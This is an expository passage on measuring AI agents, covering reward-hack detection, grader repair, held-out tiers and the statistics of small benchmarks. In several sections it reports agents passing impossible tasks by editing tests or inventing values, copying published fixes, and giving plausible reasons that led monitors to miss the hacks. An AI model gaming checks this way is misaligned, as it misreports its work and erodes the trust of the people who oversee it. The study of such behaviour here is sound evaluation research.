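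A language model wrote the altered tests, so the team had to confirm that they were impossible to pass. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the team submitted both the original correct fix and an empty one, and discarded any alteration that either could pass. This removed 8.8% of the changed values and 3.4% of the contradictory tests. The team did not run this check on the tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, because they have no standard solutions.

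In the study, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with a contradictory test. It passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed value.

These rates depend on what the agents could see and do. The agents were allowed to read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and report a faulty task reduced its pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests from 54% to 9%. A rate from planted tasks therefore describes an agent's behaviour under particular conditions and can't be used as the value of f on another benchmark.

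The team in the hypothetical comparison could give both agents the same set of impossible tasks, such as invoices with the amount blacked out. If B's agent enters a made-up amount much more often than A's, the team has reason to inspect B's passes on ordinary tasks more closely. Similar rates would be weaker evidence against exploitation, because the planted problem may not resemble the flaw that B's agent found in the real grader.

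### Reading transcripts

A judge model can read every transcript, but its accuracy varies with the type of task. The impossible tasks test this accuracy directly, because an agent can pass them only by departing from the description. Two monitor models flagged 86% to 89% of such passes on the LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 flagged 57% to 65%. In some of the runs the monitors missed, the agent gave a plausible reason for its change, such as compatibility with older versions of the software.

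Two model judges can agree and both be wrong. The *BaitBench* judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. Prasad and colleagues also collected human labels for 31 deliberately hard runs and set aside the unclear cases, which left 25. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of these. The judges agreed with each other on 23, but on five of those 23 both differed from the human label. Because the runs were chosen to be hard, 19 out of 25 isn't an estimate of the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

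A third judge from another company, GLM-5.2, labelled every run and classified 59.5% of them as reward hacking, close to the first two judges' average. All the judges had the hidden test scores, which most evaluators don't have and which in many cases reveal whether a run is reward hacking. Even with those scores, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs on the coin-flip task and another flagged 21.0%, so a team's reported rate could have almost doubled depending on which judge it used.

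An agent's comments on its own work can help a reader detect exploitation. In 92.4% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent showed at least some awareness of the problem, although often only as a general worry about overfitting. However, the instruction against shortcuts changed what agents wrote more than what they did. Among pairs of runs in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without the instruction, it explicitly admitted that the method was invalid in 9.7% of runs without the instruction and 26.5% of runs with it. A monitor that looks for admissions would therefore have flagged more of the runs with the instruction, even though the agent took the shortcut in both cases.

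*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested detectors on 517 coding transcripts, 249 of which contained no reward hacks. A language model generated the transcripts, and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Detectors did worse on hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than on those visible in the form of the code.

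The paper sometimes describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but defines it as a macro F1 score. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks that the detector finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the corresponding score for clean transcripts. Because the set is split about evenly between hacked and clean transcripts, random guessing would score about 50%, so the 45% for single transcripts may be no better than guessing. The gain from comparing transcripts suggests that a reviewer should look at several attempts at the same task side by side.

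Flags can be more reliable when the detector checks something narrower, such as where each correct answer came from. Sediqin and colleagues did this with a program that searched for the answer's values in the files the agent had read and the output of its commands. A judge model classified the unclear cases. On Agents' Last Exam, the program flagged 1 of the 22 recorded passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of the 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The team checked by hand all 49 flagged runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, including runs that had not passed, and all 14 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and confirmed every flag.

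The tracing misses some cases. When the team inserted the correct answer into clean runs, the program flagged 36 of 38 runs where the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where the agent's code had written it. A flag means only that the answer has no visible derivation, so the agent may not have intended to cheat. Even with these limits, the tenfold difference between two agents on the same tasks can distort a comparison.

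The same team applied its four conditions for trusting a pass to Terminal-Bench, where 76 of 180 recorded passes met all of them. The other 104 were not all exploits. The most common reason for rejecting a pass was that the agent did not get the same result in repeated runs.

### How many runs should people check?

Human review is the most expensive detection method, so teams often check only a sample. The sample has to be random if the team wants to estimate what share of all passes are false. Checking the runs that a judge model flagged is a good way to find flaws, but false passes will usually be more common among those runs than among all passes.

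If auditors check 30 randomly chosen passes and find none false, the 95% upper bound on the share of false passes is about 9.5%. This is the share v at which the chance of finding none false, (1 − v)³⁰, is 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of passes checked gives a quick approximation of the bound. To lower the bound to 5%, auditors would need to check 59 passes and find none false, and to lower it to 1%, they would need 299.

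This calculation treats the 30 passes as a sample from a much larger number. B has only 32 passes, so if 30 of them were correct, at most two could be false. But the 9.5% bound still applies because the team wants to know how B performs on office tasks in general. At B's pass rate of 53.3%, a false share of 9.5% amounts to about 5 percentage points. Even if an audit of 30 passes found no false ones, half of B's 10-point lead could still be false.

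The team must audit both methods at the same rate. Suppose A and B each had four false passes. If auditors checked all of B's passes and a quarter of A's, they would remove four from B and, on average, one from A. A would gain three tasks relative to B only because the audit rates differed. The team could multiply the number of false passes found in A by four, but a quarter of A's passes might easily include no false ones, and the estimate would then be zero.

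Auditors can bias the comparison by looking harder at one method, even if they audit both at the same rate. Someone who knows that B's agent trained against the grader may spend longer on its runs and give A's the benefit of the doubt. The team should remove the method names, mix the runs together, and give every auditor the same written definition of success. It should also hide the grader's verdict. In *TeamBench*, judge models agreed far more often when they could see that verdict, and people may defer to it too.

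Auditors need to check failures too, because an audit of passes can only lower a score and can't find correct answers that the grader rejected. A's agent has 34 recorded failures. If three of them were correct bills that the grader rejected over a detail such as "412.5", A would have 28 true passes and B only 27.

Checking a random sample of both passes and failures gives a direct estimate of the true success rate. If q is the observed pass rate, v the share of passes that are false, and u the share of recorded failures that were really successes, the true rate is q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u. The agent in the first section had 48 passes in 100 runs, of which 12 were false, and 4 of its 52 recorded failures were really successes. The formula gives 0.36 + 0.04, or 40%.

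### Correcting the pass rate for f and s

If a team already knows a grader's f and s, it can correct a pass rate without auditing new runs. The earlier formula for the observed pass rate, q = p·s + (1 − p)·f, is the same as q = f + p(s − f). Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives the true success rate:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

For the same agent, with f = 0.2 and s = 0.9, the formula gives (0.48 − 0.2)/0.7, which is again 40%. The formula works only if s is greater than f, and even then it can give impossible answers. An observed pass rate of 15% with this grader would give a true rate of about −7%, which means either that the agent was unlucky or that the assumed f is too high for it.

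The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. If auditors knew the true result of all 100 runs, the 95% interval around 40% would be about 10 points either way. With the corrected rate, the interval grows to 14 points either way, even if f and s are known exactly, because dividing by s − f also divides the sampling error by s − f.

Usually they are estimates as well. When the estimates of q, f and s come from separate samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

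Var(p) ≈ [Var(q) + (1 − p)²·Var(f) + p²·Var(s)]/(s − f)²

If the team estimated f from 30 true failures and s from 30 true successes, the interval would widen to about 20 points either way. The difference between two agents, each corrected with its own estimates, would then be uncertain by about 28 points, which is far too much to judge a 10-point lead.

The formula also assumes that f and s apply to the agent being scored. Correcting B's score with A's f would leave most of B's false passes in place. With only 60 runs per agent, checking every run is simpler and leaves no error rates to estimate.

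### Repairing the grader

A team that finds a flaw in a grader can fix it, but the stricter grader may also reject correct work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automated these fixes and measured their effects on both exploits and correct work. The method first moves the grader into a separate environment that receives only the agent's output. One model then looks for ways to pass without doing the task, and a second model changes the grader to block each one the first finds.

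Before accepting a change, the system checks that it doesn't alter what the task requires, then confirms that known correct solutions still pass and that a fresh agent can still solve the task. In one case, a proposed repair accepted all 11 saved solutions, but the fresh agent's attempt showed that the repair would have excluded a file that a new, equally valid solution needed.

Repairing the graders for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks made them harder to exploit, but they are still far from secure. When Claude Opus 5 deliberately tried to pass without doing the task, its success rate fell from 69.9% before the repairs to 12.1% after. When the model could read the grader's code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%.

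The team also measured how often three models passed the tasks when attempting them normally, before and after the repairs. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

| Pass rate per attempt, before → after | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | 90.5% → 92.5% | 93.1% → 91.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 95.6% → 96.9% | 98.7% → 98.1% | 92.5% → 90.6% |
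| SETA (155 tasks) | 94.2% → 90.3% | 95.3% → 90.3% | 92.5% → 84.5% |

The rates stayed within about two points of their original values on Terminal-Bench and KernelBench but fell by 4 to 8 points on SETA. Without the checks on each change, Claude Opus 5's pass rate on Terminal-Bench fell sharply, to 71.2%.

These figures may make the repairs look safer than they are, because Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that a model could still solve after the grader moved to its separate environment. But the pass rates come from the graders' verdicts, with no check on whether each pass was legitimate, so some of the drop on SETA could come from the repaired graders correctly rejecting false passes.

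On SETA, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 1.7 points to 5.8 under the repaired graders. The larger lead could be closer to the truth, because the repaired graders reject more of Gemini's false passes, or a new error, because they reject more of its correct work. Auditors could find out which by checking the runs that fail only under the repaired graders.

The team in the invented comparison could repair its grader and test both agents again, but B's agent would still have trained on the old rewards. That training may have taught it to be careless about due dates, and the repaired grader would mark it down for this. To find out how well reinforcement learning works with a sound grader, the team would have to retrain B's agent.

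## What does a held-out tier show, and what does it miss?

A held-out tier shows whether a gain survives a particular change from the training tasks. It can't expose a shortcut that relies on something the change didn't affect. In the invented comparison, the same grader judged all three tiers, so comparing the tiers could not have revealed that five of B's passes were false.

### What can change from training

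| What changes | Claim that a gain supports | Shortcut that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Instance: a new supplier, amount and date | The agent does the trained kinds of task better when the details are new | Habits that suit the template, such as a fixed sequence of clicks |
| Template: new kinds of task in the same software | The agent uses this software better | Habits that suit the software, such as trusting its default values |
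| Domain: an application that doesn't appear in training | The agent does better in unfamiliar software | Regularities in how the benchmark presents all its tasks |
| Protocol, scaffold or grader: tasks presented, run or judged differently | The gain doesn't depend on the part that changed | Anything both versions share, such as answers the model has memorized |

New instances, templates and applications are progressively further from the agent's training tasks, but a new protocol can leave the tasks unchanged. Suppose every attachment in the benchmark has the amount due on its last line. An agent that copies the last number it sees will enter the right amount in the instance, template and application tiers. If the team moves the amount due to the top of the page, that agent will fail even on new instances of its training templates.

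A tier must also be as new to the model as its label suggests. Before training their coding model, Mehta and Chen removed every task from any repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro or DeepSWE. If they had removed only the exact benchmark tasks, the model could still have learned those repositories' conventions, and a gain would have supported only a claim about new tasks in familiar repositories.

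### Reading the tiers of the invented comparison

B's reported lead over A is 20 points on new instances, 10 on new templates and 0 in the new application. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught B's agent the training templates but little that carries over to other software.

The audit weakens that reading. When only true passes are counted, B leads by one task in each of the first two tiers and by none in the third. The steep decline in its reported lead came mostly from its false passes on new instances. From the reported tier scores alone, the team could not have known whether B's agent had learned to do the trained tasks or only what the grader overlooks on them.

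The later tiers may be harder, so lower scores there don't show that the agents failed to generalize. The script H has no training, and the number of tasks it passes also falls, from 9 to 6 to 3. In the new application, both agents pass 5 of the 20 tasks, but this tie doesn't show that training was useless there, because the untrained model might pass 1 or it might pass 5. The team would have to run the untrained model on every tier to find out.

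The overall gap is the average of the tier gaps, weighted by each tier's share of the tasks. With 20 tasks per tier, B's reported lead is (20 + 10 + 0)/3, or 10 points. If the benchmark had 40 new instances, 10 new templates and 10 tasks in the new application, the same pass rates would give a lead of 15 points. With 10, 10 and 40 tasks, the lead would be 5 points.

The right mix depends on how the agent will be used. A company that wants an agent to enter bills all day should give new instances most of the weight, while a company that often changes its software should give them less. The team should choose its weights before seeing the results and report each tier separately, so that readers can apply their own. If a tier has only 10 tasks, each task is worth 10 points, so the tier's gap will be very uncertain.

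### Shortcuts that every task shares

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task-specific shortcuts from benchmark-wide ones. A task-specific shortcut depends on recognizing a particular task, such as opening a known document whenever a certain question appears. It raises the score on tasks the method has used but fails on new ones. A benchmark-wide shortcut depends on the protocol, which held-out tasks share, so it raises the score on both used and held-out tasks.

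The paper studies methods that improve the scaffold without changing the model. A second model reads the scores and transcripts, rewrites the scaffold, and repeats this for several rounds. Some of the resulting changes are legitimate adaptation, such as writing multiple-choice answers in the format the scorer expects. Preferring option C because correct answers are often there is a shortcut. Shuffling the options removes that shortcut without changing the questions.

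The team's test similarly keeps the tasks fixed, changes the protocol, and measures the improved scaffold's gain in score over the original before and after the change. The gain stays the same if the new protocol lowers both scores equally, so if it shrinks, it depended on the old protocol.

One of the benchmarks, OfficeQA, contains questions about U.S. Treasury documents. In these documents, 95.2% of the statements that give a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", appear directly above a table. An early improved scaffold scored 8.16 points higher than the original on 49 questions. When the team changed the format of the search results, the improved scaffold scored 5.10 points lower than the original. The team suspects that it relied on the usual position of units and notes.

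The team also used SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. They put each software problem's description between a pair of tags and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. Automatic checks confirmed that the original description was recoverable, that the agent could see the same lines of code, and that the correct fix still passed. HarnessEvolve, an existing method for improving scaffolds, gained 8.57 points over the original scaffold before these changes and 3.81 points after them.

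This result comes from only 21 tasks. Each scaffold ran each task five times, for 105 runs. The gain fell from nine extra passes to four, and a single task's five runs could account for that whole drop. Earlier in the experiment, the team tried the same change on another improved scaffold, using two sets of ten tasks. That scaffold's gain rose by 16 points on one set and fell by 16 on the other.

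Zhu and colleagues also report that their own method, CHASE, kept 10.48 points of its 11.43-point gain on the 21 tasks. The tasks were new to both methods, but CHASE had selected its final scaffold partly for keeping its gain under this change of protocol, which was new to HarnessEvolve. The difference between the two methods' scores was also small enough to be due to chance.

The synthetic benchmark, Syn-Ledger, gives stronger evidence because it has 208 test tasks and shortcuts that the team built in and could remove. HarnessEvolve gained 11.70 points with the shortcuts and 3.04 without them, a difference of 8.66 points (95% interval 2.40 to 14.90). Removing the shortcuts also made the tasks much harder, lowering the original scaffold's score from 81.89% to 15.22%. CHASE still gained 23.08 points on this harder version, so there was room to improve.

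Looking up the answer can also be a benchmark-wide shortcut. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks again. It may have failed some of the other 114 by chance. Holding out more tasks would not have exposed the copying, because their fixes are on GitHub too.

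A gain that disappears under a new protocol may come from a sensible but fragile improvement rather than a shortcut. Whether that fragility matters depends on what stays constant in real use. An agent can safely rely on the name of a field if the makers of the accounts software guarantee it, but relying on the order of the fields is riskier because few interfaces guarantee that order.

### The same tasks in another scaffold

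On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mehta and Chen's coding model gained 6.3 points in OpenCode, where it had trained, and 5.6 in a second run there. In Terminus 2, where it had not trained, it gained 1.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to +5.4). Its score on SWE-bench Verified changed by −0.5 points (interval −2.7 to +1.8).

All three of the coding model's headline gains were measured in the OpenCode scaffold, so training may have mostly taught the model to work in OpenCode. However, the team also ran SWE-bench Verified in OpenCode, and a model that had only become better at using the scaffold should have improved there too.

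The smaller gain in Terminus 2 could also be due to chance. The two gains differ by 4.7 points. If they were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −1 to 10 points.

Terminus 2 may also already do some of what the model learned in training. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this on a travel-planning benchmark in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*. They improved a scaffold, recorded runs in it, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on those runs with supervised learning. On 72 held-out tasks in the original scaffold, one fine-tuned version scored 0.454, and the model without fine-tuning scored 0.323. In the improved scaffold, they scored 0.449 and 0.442. The fine-tuned model no longer needed the improved scaffold, so a test only in that scaffold, where its training data was recorded, would have shown almost no gain.

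In Mehta and Chen's experiment, the untrained model likewise scored higher in Terminus 2 (65.8%) than in OpenCode (63.9%), although the difference is small. The faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench Verified could have rejected correct work and hidden a real improvement.

Other settings can matter as much as the scaffold. On software tasks from repositories kept out of training, the coding model gained 8.6 points at medium reasoning effort, the setting it had trained with. At full effort it gained 2.4, and the interval for that gain includes zero. The team's chart-reading model gained 11.2 points on the Chartography benchmark with tools and 0.2 without them. It had learned to measure charts by writing code, a real skill that it could not use without the code tool.

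The document model gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench (interval 5.2 to 11.0), which shows that a gain can also carry over to very different conditions. The model was trained on questions about PDF files and graded by a judge model, while AutomationBench has different tools, a different scaffold and programmed checks as its grader. Among tasks with a spreadsheet, the share in which the agent never read Google Sheets or Drive fell from 27.5% to 11.7%. A shortcut in the training protocol is unlikely to explain the gain, because AutomationBench shares so little of that protocol.

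Surge AI sells the training data, so it has an interest in reporting large gains, but it also published the unflattering results. Separating the explanations for the coding model would require training copies of it in different scaffolds and testing every copy in every scaffold. The team in the invented comparison could do the same with A and B, and include the untrained model.

### Searching and reporting on the same tasks

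A task stops being held out once a method uses its result to decide what to do next. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on automatic scaffold improvement for using a benchmark's tests to guide the search and then reporting scores on the same benchmark.

The team divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. On the 34 test tasks, the chosen scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points.

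Wang and colleagues see a sharp contrast with the gains on tasks used in the search, but how sharp it is depends on the measure. When they searched and reported on the same 89 tasks, the average chance of passing in one attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The search solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once in five rounds, while the original scaffold solved 82.0% in five attempts. The apparent 11-point gain from 67.6% to 79.0% therefore came from having five chances. The final test was also small, with two runs on each of 34 tasks. Changes of +1.2 and −1.4 points amount to about one run each, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

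Scaffold improvements can carry over to new tasks. Tian and colleagues split their travel-planning benchmark before running any experiments, made every decision on 48 tasks and used the other 72 only for reporting. For Qwen3.5-4B, the improved scaffold raised the score by 0.143 on the 48 tasks and by 0.133 on the 72 held-out tasks. This small model had often failed because it repeated the same action or ran out of steps, which a scaffold can prevent on almost any task. But the held-out tasks use the same protocol as the other 48, so the gain could still come from a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark.

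A held-out tier is the wrong test for a method meant only to adapt to each task separately. Wang and colleagues also let an agent revise its scaffold separately for each ARC-AGI-3 game while it played. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 this way, compared with 43.3 when it made repeated attempts in a fixed scaffold under the same limit on actions. The researchers claim that the agent can adapt to the game it is playing, not that the revised scaffold would help in another game.

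### How choosing the best result inflates it

A team can keep every held-out task out of training and still use those tasks to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Suppose method B produces five checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50%. On 60 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 6.5 points. The highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will appear, on average, about 7.5 points better than it is.

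However, all five checkpoints attempt the same 60 tasks, so the errors in their scores are partly shared. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score rises and the choice between checkpoints is unaffected. If each checkpoint has an 80% chance of passing each of 30 tasks and a 20% chance of passing each of the other 30, choosing the best of five produces an average spurious gain of about 6.0 points. If every checkpoint always passed the same tasks, there would be no spurious gain.

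| Equally good checkpoints | Spurious gain, independent errors | Spurious gain, half the tasks at 80% and half at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 9.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 20 | 12.1 points | 9.6 points |

If the team in the invented comparison had chosen B's checkpoint this way but used A's last one, selection alone could explain more than half of B's reported 10-point lead and all of the 3.3-point lead that remained after the audit.

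Checkpoints usually differ somewhat in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much. If h² is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences, then on average the same share of the winner's lead over the average of all checkpoints, including the winner, is real. The rest disappears on a new measurement. When all the checkpoints are equally good, h² is zero and, on average, the whole lead disappears.

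The bias is worse when most changes do harm. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. A team that keeps the change only if it appears to help will keep it about one time in six. By the paper's formula, the measurements in those cases will be about 3.1 points too high on average, so the team will record an average gain of about 1 point instead of a loss of 2.

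Zhu and colleagues report an example from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. A method called Meta-Harness chose the best of nine scaffolds using 30 questions, on which the chosen scaffold scored 84.44% and the original scored 81.11%. On 45 sealed questions, the chosen scaffold scored 9.78 points below the original, with an interval from −16.89 to −2.67. If the candidates had all been equal to the original, the difference on the sealed questions should have been about zero, so the chosen scaffold was probably worse than the original.

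Tian and colleagues measured the winner again after every accepted change, which removes the luck of a single run. They calculate that choosing among 10 to 30 candidates on one run each could inflate a score by up to 0.05 or 0.06, more than the 0.035 they treat as noise. Averaging four runs halves that maximum. Repeating the same tasks can't show whether the chosen candidate suits those tasks in particular, so the team also needed the 72 tasks it had set aside.

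*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines the same problem in searches for better prompts. One of the methods it compares is to choose the winning prompt on one part of the evaluation set and report its score on the other. An even split of a 60-task benchmark would leave 30 tasks for the reported score and raise the standard error of a 50% score from 6.5 to 9.1 percentage points.

### Why a held-out set wears out

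A team that chooses among five checkpoints can correct for five comparisons if it lists the checkpoints in advance. But teams usually look at the scores, change the training and test again, which is harder to correct for. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) explains why. Each new agent depends on the held-out tasks through the earlier scores, so the agent and the tasks are no longer independent. This can happen even if no one on the team reads a held-out task.

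The Thresholdout algorithm limits what each test reveals about the held-out set. It compares a result on the training set with the result on the held-out set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ too much, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. With this limit, analysts can provably run many more tests on the same held-out set before the results become misleading.

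Such a scheme works better with more tasks. Another of their results is that if earlier answers have revealed k bits of information, the chance that the next analysis fails to generalize rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. For an agent tested once on 60 tasks, the chance that its score is off by more than 20 percentage points is at most 1.6%, by a standard bound. After five yes-or-no answers, that limit is 32 times as high, or about 53%, which is useless as a guarantee. With 600 tasks, the limit after five answers is far below one in a billion.

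A small benchmark therefore can't protect much against repeated use. The team in the invented comparison would do better to hold out some tasks, make all its choices using the others, and run the held-out tasks only once, after finalizing both agents.

How to define the tiers is one of those choices. After seeing the results, someone who prefers B could drop the new application as outside the benchmark's purpose, which would raise B's lead from 10 points to 15. Someone who prefers A could call the new application the only real test of generalization and report a tie. Both could give plausible reasons, and readers couldn't tell whether either had chosen the definition before seeing the results.

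### Hard tiers and regression to the mean

When most agents pass nearly every task, benchmark designers often select the tasks that agents still fail and call them a hard tier. Selecting tasks this way can make two equally capable agents score differently.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 60 tasks. In one run it fails about 30, and a designer makes those the hard tier. The agent's score on the tier is zero because the designer chose only tasks it had failed. In a second run, the same agent will pass about half of them. An equally good second agent would also pass about half, and would appear to lead the first agent's original score by 50 points.

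This is regression to the mean. Some of the failures came from bad luck that doesn't repeat. The effect is weaker when tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 30 tasks and a 20% chance of passing each of another 30, it will again fail about 30, but it will pass only about a third of those on a second run.

In the invented comparison, A failed 34 tasks. If the team made those the hard tier, A would score zero and B would pass between 6 and 22 of them, depending on how many tasks both agents passed. If the team instead chose the 28 tasks that B failed, B would score zero and A could pass up to 16.

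Using several models to choose the tasks reduces this problem but can still favour some systems. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has 642 tasks, including a Hard split of 51. Zhu and colleagues, who drew their 21 test tasks from the Hard split, report that it consists of tasks that at least two of five model families failed. Dan and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 94.9% of the full set and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 93.2%. On the Hard split, Gemini passed 58.8% and Sonnet 88.2%.

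If both scores come from the same runs, Gemini failed about 12 of the other 591 tasks and Sonnet about 38. Sonnet may well be better at the hardest tasks, but the same pattern would appear if the split was chosen partly based on Gemini's failures but not Sonnet's. The 29-point gap alone therefore doesn't show which system handles difficult software tasks better.

Running A again on the 34 tasks it failed would remove the bad luck from its score, but the tier would still consist of tasks that suit A poorly. Choosing the tasks that the untrained model fails would be fairer, since both agents started from that model. To measure how much either agent had improved, the team would have to run the untrained model on those tasks again, because its first score on them would be zero by construction.

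## How large a difference can a small number of tasks reveal?

If two agents each attempt the same 60 tasks once and pass about half of them, the leader usually has to be about 13 percentage points ahead before chance is an unlikely explanation. In the invented comparison, B's reported lead over A is 10 points, which falls to 3.3 after the audit. Even with a perfect grader, a 10-point lead on these tasks would not rule out that A's agent is as good as B's.

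### Three sources of chance

B's pass count would probably have been different if the team had written 60 other office tasks, if B's agent had made a different early choice in some of its runs, or if training had used another random seed. (A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the effect of the choice of tasks data noise, and the effect of how each run happens to go prediction noise. Their variances add up:

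total variance = variance of the success rate between tasks + average variance between attempts at the same task

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 30 tasks and a 20% chance of passing each of another 30. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from differences between tasks and 0.16 from differences between attempts. With K attempts at each of N tasks, the standard error of the agent's score is √[(0.09 + 0.16/K)/N]. For 60 tasks, that is 6.5 points with one attempt per task and 4.7 points with four. More attempts cannot reduce it below 3.9 points, because they measure the agent's performance on these 60 tasks more precisely but add no information about other tasks.

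Wang illustrates this with two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. Each model gives the same answers every time it takes the test, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Repeating the test would produce the same 2-point lead every time. But with a new set of 100 questions, either model's count of correct answers would typically change by about 5, so the lead is weak evidence about which model is better.

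The choice of tasks matters unless the claim is about those particular tasks. For example, if an agent proves a famous open conjecture, nobody needs a larger sample of conjectures to confirm that it did. But a claim that B's agent is better at office work depends on which office tasks the team happened to write.

Chance in a run affects each task separately, so it partly averages out over many tasks. But a lucky training seed can make the agent better at all the tasks at once, and then adding more tasks or attempts will not remove the effect.

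### An interval for one pass count

In the new application, A and B each passed 5 of 20 tasks. The usual 95% confidence interval treats the observed pass rate as normally distributed. It is p̂ ± 1.96·√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], where p̂ is the observed pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For both A and B, this gives 6% to 44%.

The Wilson interval uses the same two numbers but holds up better on small samples. With z = 1.96, its limits are

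[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 5 of 20, this is (0.346 ± 0.213)/1.192, or about 11% to 47%.

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about how likely each true success rate is before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then after S passes in n tasks the rate follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution. For 5 passes in 20 tasks, that is Beta(6, 16), and its middle 95% also runs from about 11% to 47%. Given that assumption, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in this range. For the Wilson interval, 95% instead means that about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

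The normal approximation fails most obviously when the pass rate is close to 0 or 100%. If an agent passes 0 of 20 tasks, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent were certain to fail every future task. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often each kind of interval contains the true success rate. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation on large samples. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%, then simulated 200 sets of results per rate for each sample size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, were also too narrow on small samples, while Wilson and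 Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every size.

The shortfall is larger for the tiers in the invented comparison. If an agent with a true rate of 25% attempts 20 tasks, the normal interval contains the true rate about 89% of the time, compared with 93% for the Wilson interval.

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they repeated the experiment with other distributions, Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score and Bayesian intervals for comparing two scores.

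All of these formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks built from the same template may not be. If the 20 new instances came from only five templates, and an agent usually passed either all four instances of a template or none, the tier would contain little more information than five tasks. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, even a standard error adjusted for the grouping was too small when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate produced intervals with the right coverage.

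### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

For all 60 tasks, the Wilson intervals are 32% to 56% for A and 41% to 65% for B. They overlap a lot, but this doesn't settle the comparison, because they ignore the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. The team also knows how the results matched up task by task:

| Tasks | As reported | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents passed | 21 | 21 |
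| Only B passed | 11 | 6 |
| Only A passed | 5 | 4 |
| Neither passed | 23 | 29 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the discordant tasks. If the two agents were equally good, each discordant task would be equally likely to go to either of them, like a coin flip. The reported results have 16 discordant tasks, of which B won 11. The chance of 11 or more heads in 16 flips is

(4,368 + 1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1)/65,536 = 6,885/65,536 = 0.105

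The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads. A split this uneven in A's favour would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the result, giving p = 0.21. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

All six false passes were on tasks that the other agent failed, so each had created a discordant task. Removing them leaves 10, of which B won 6. The calculation becomes

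(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 386/1,024 = 0.377

and doubling gives p = 0.75.

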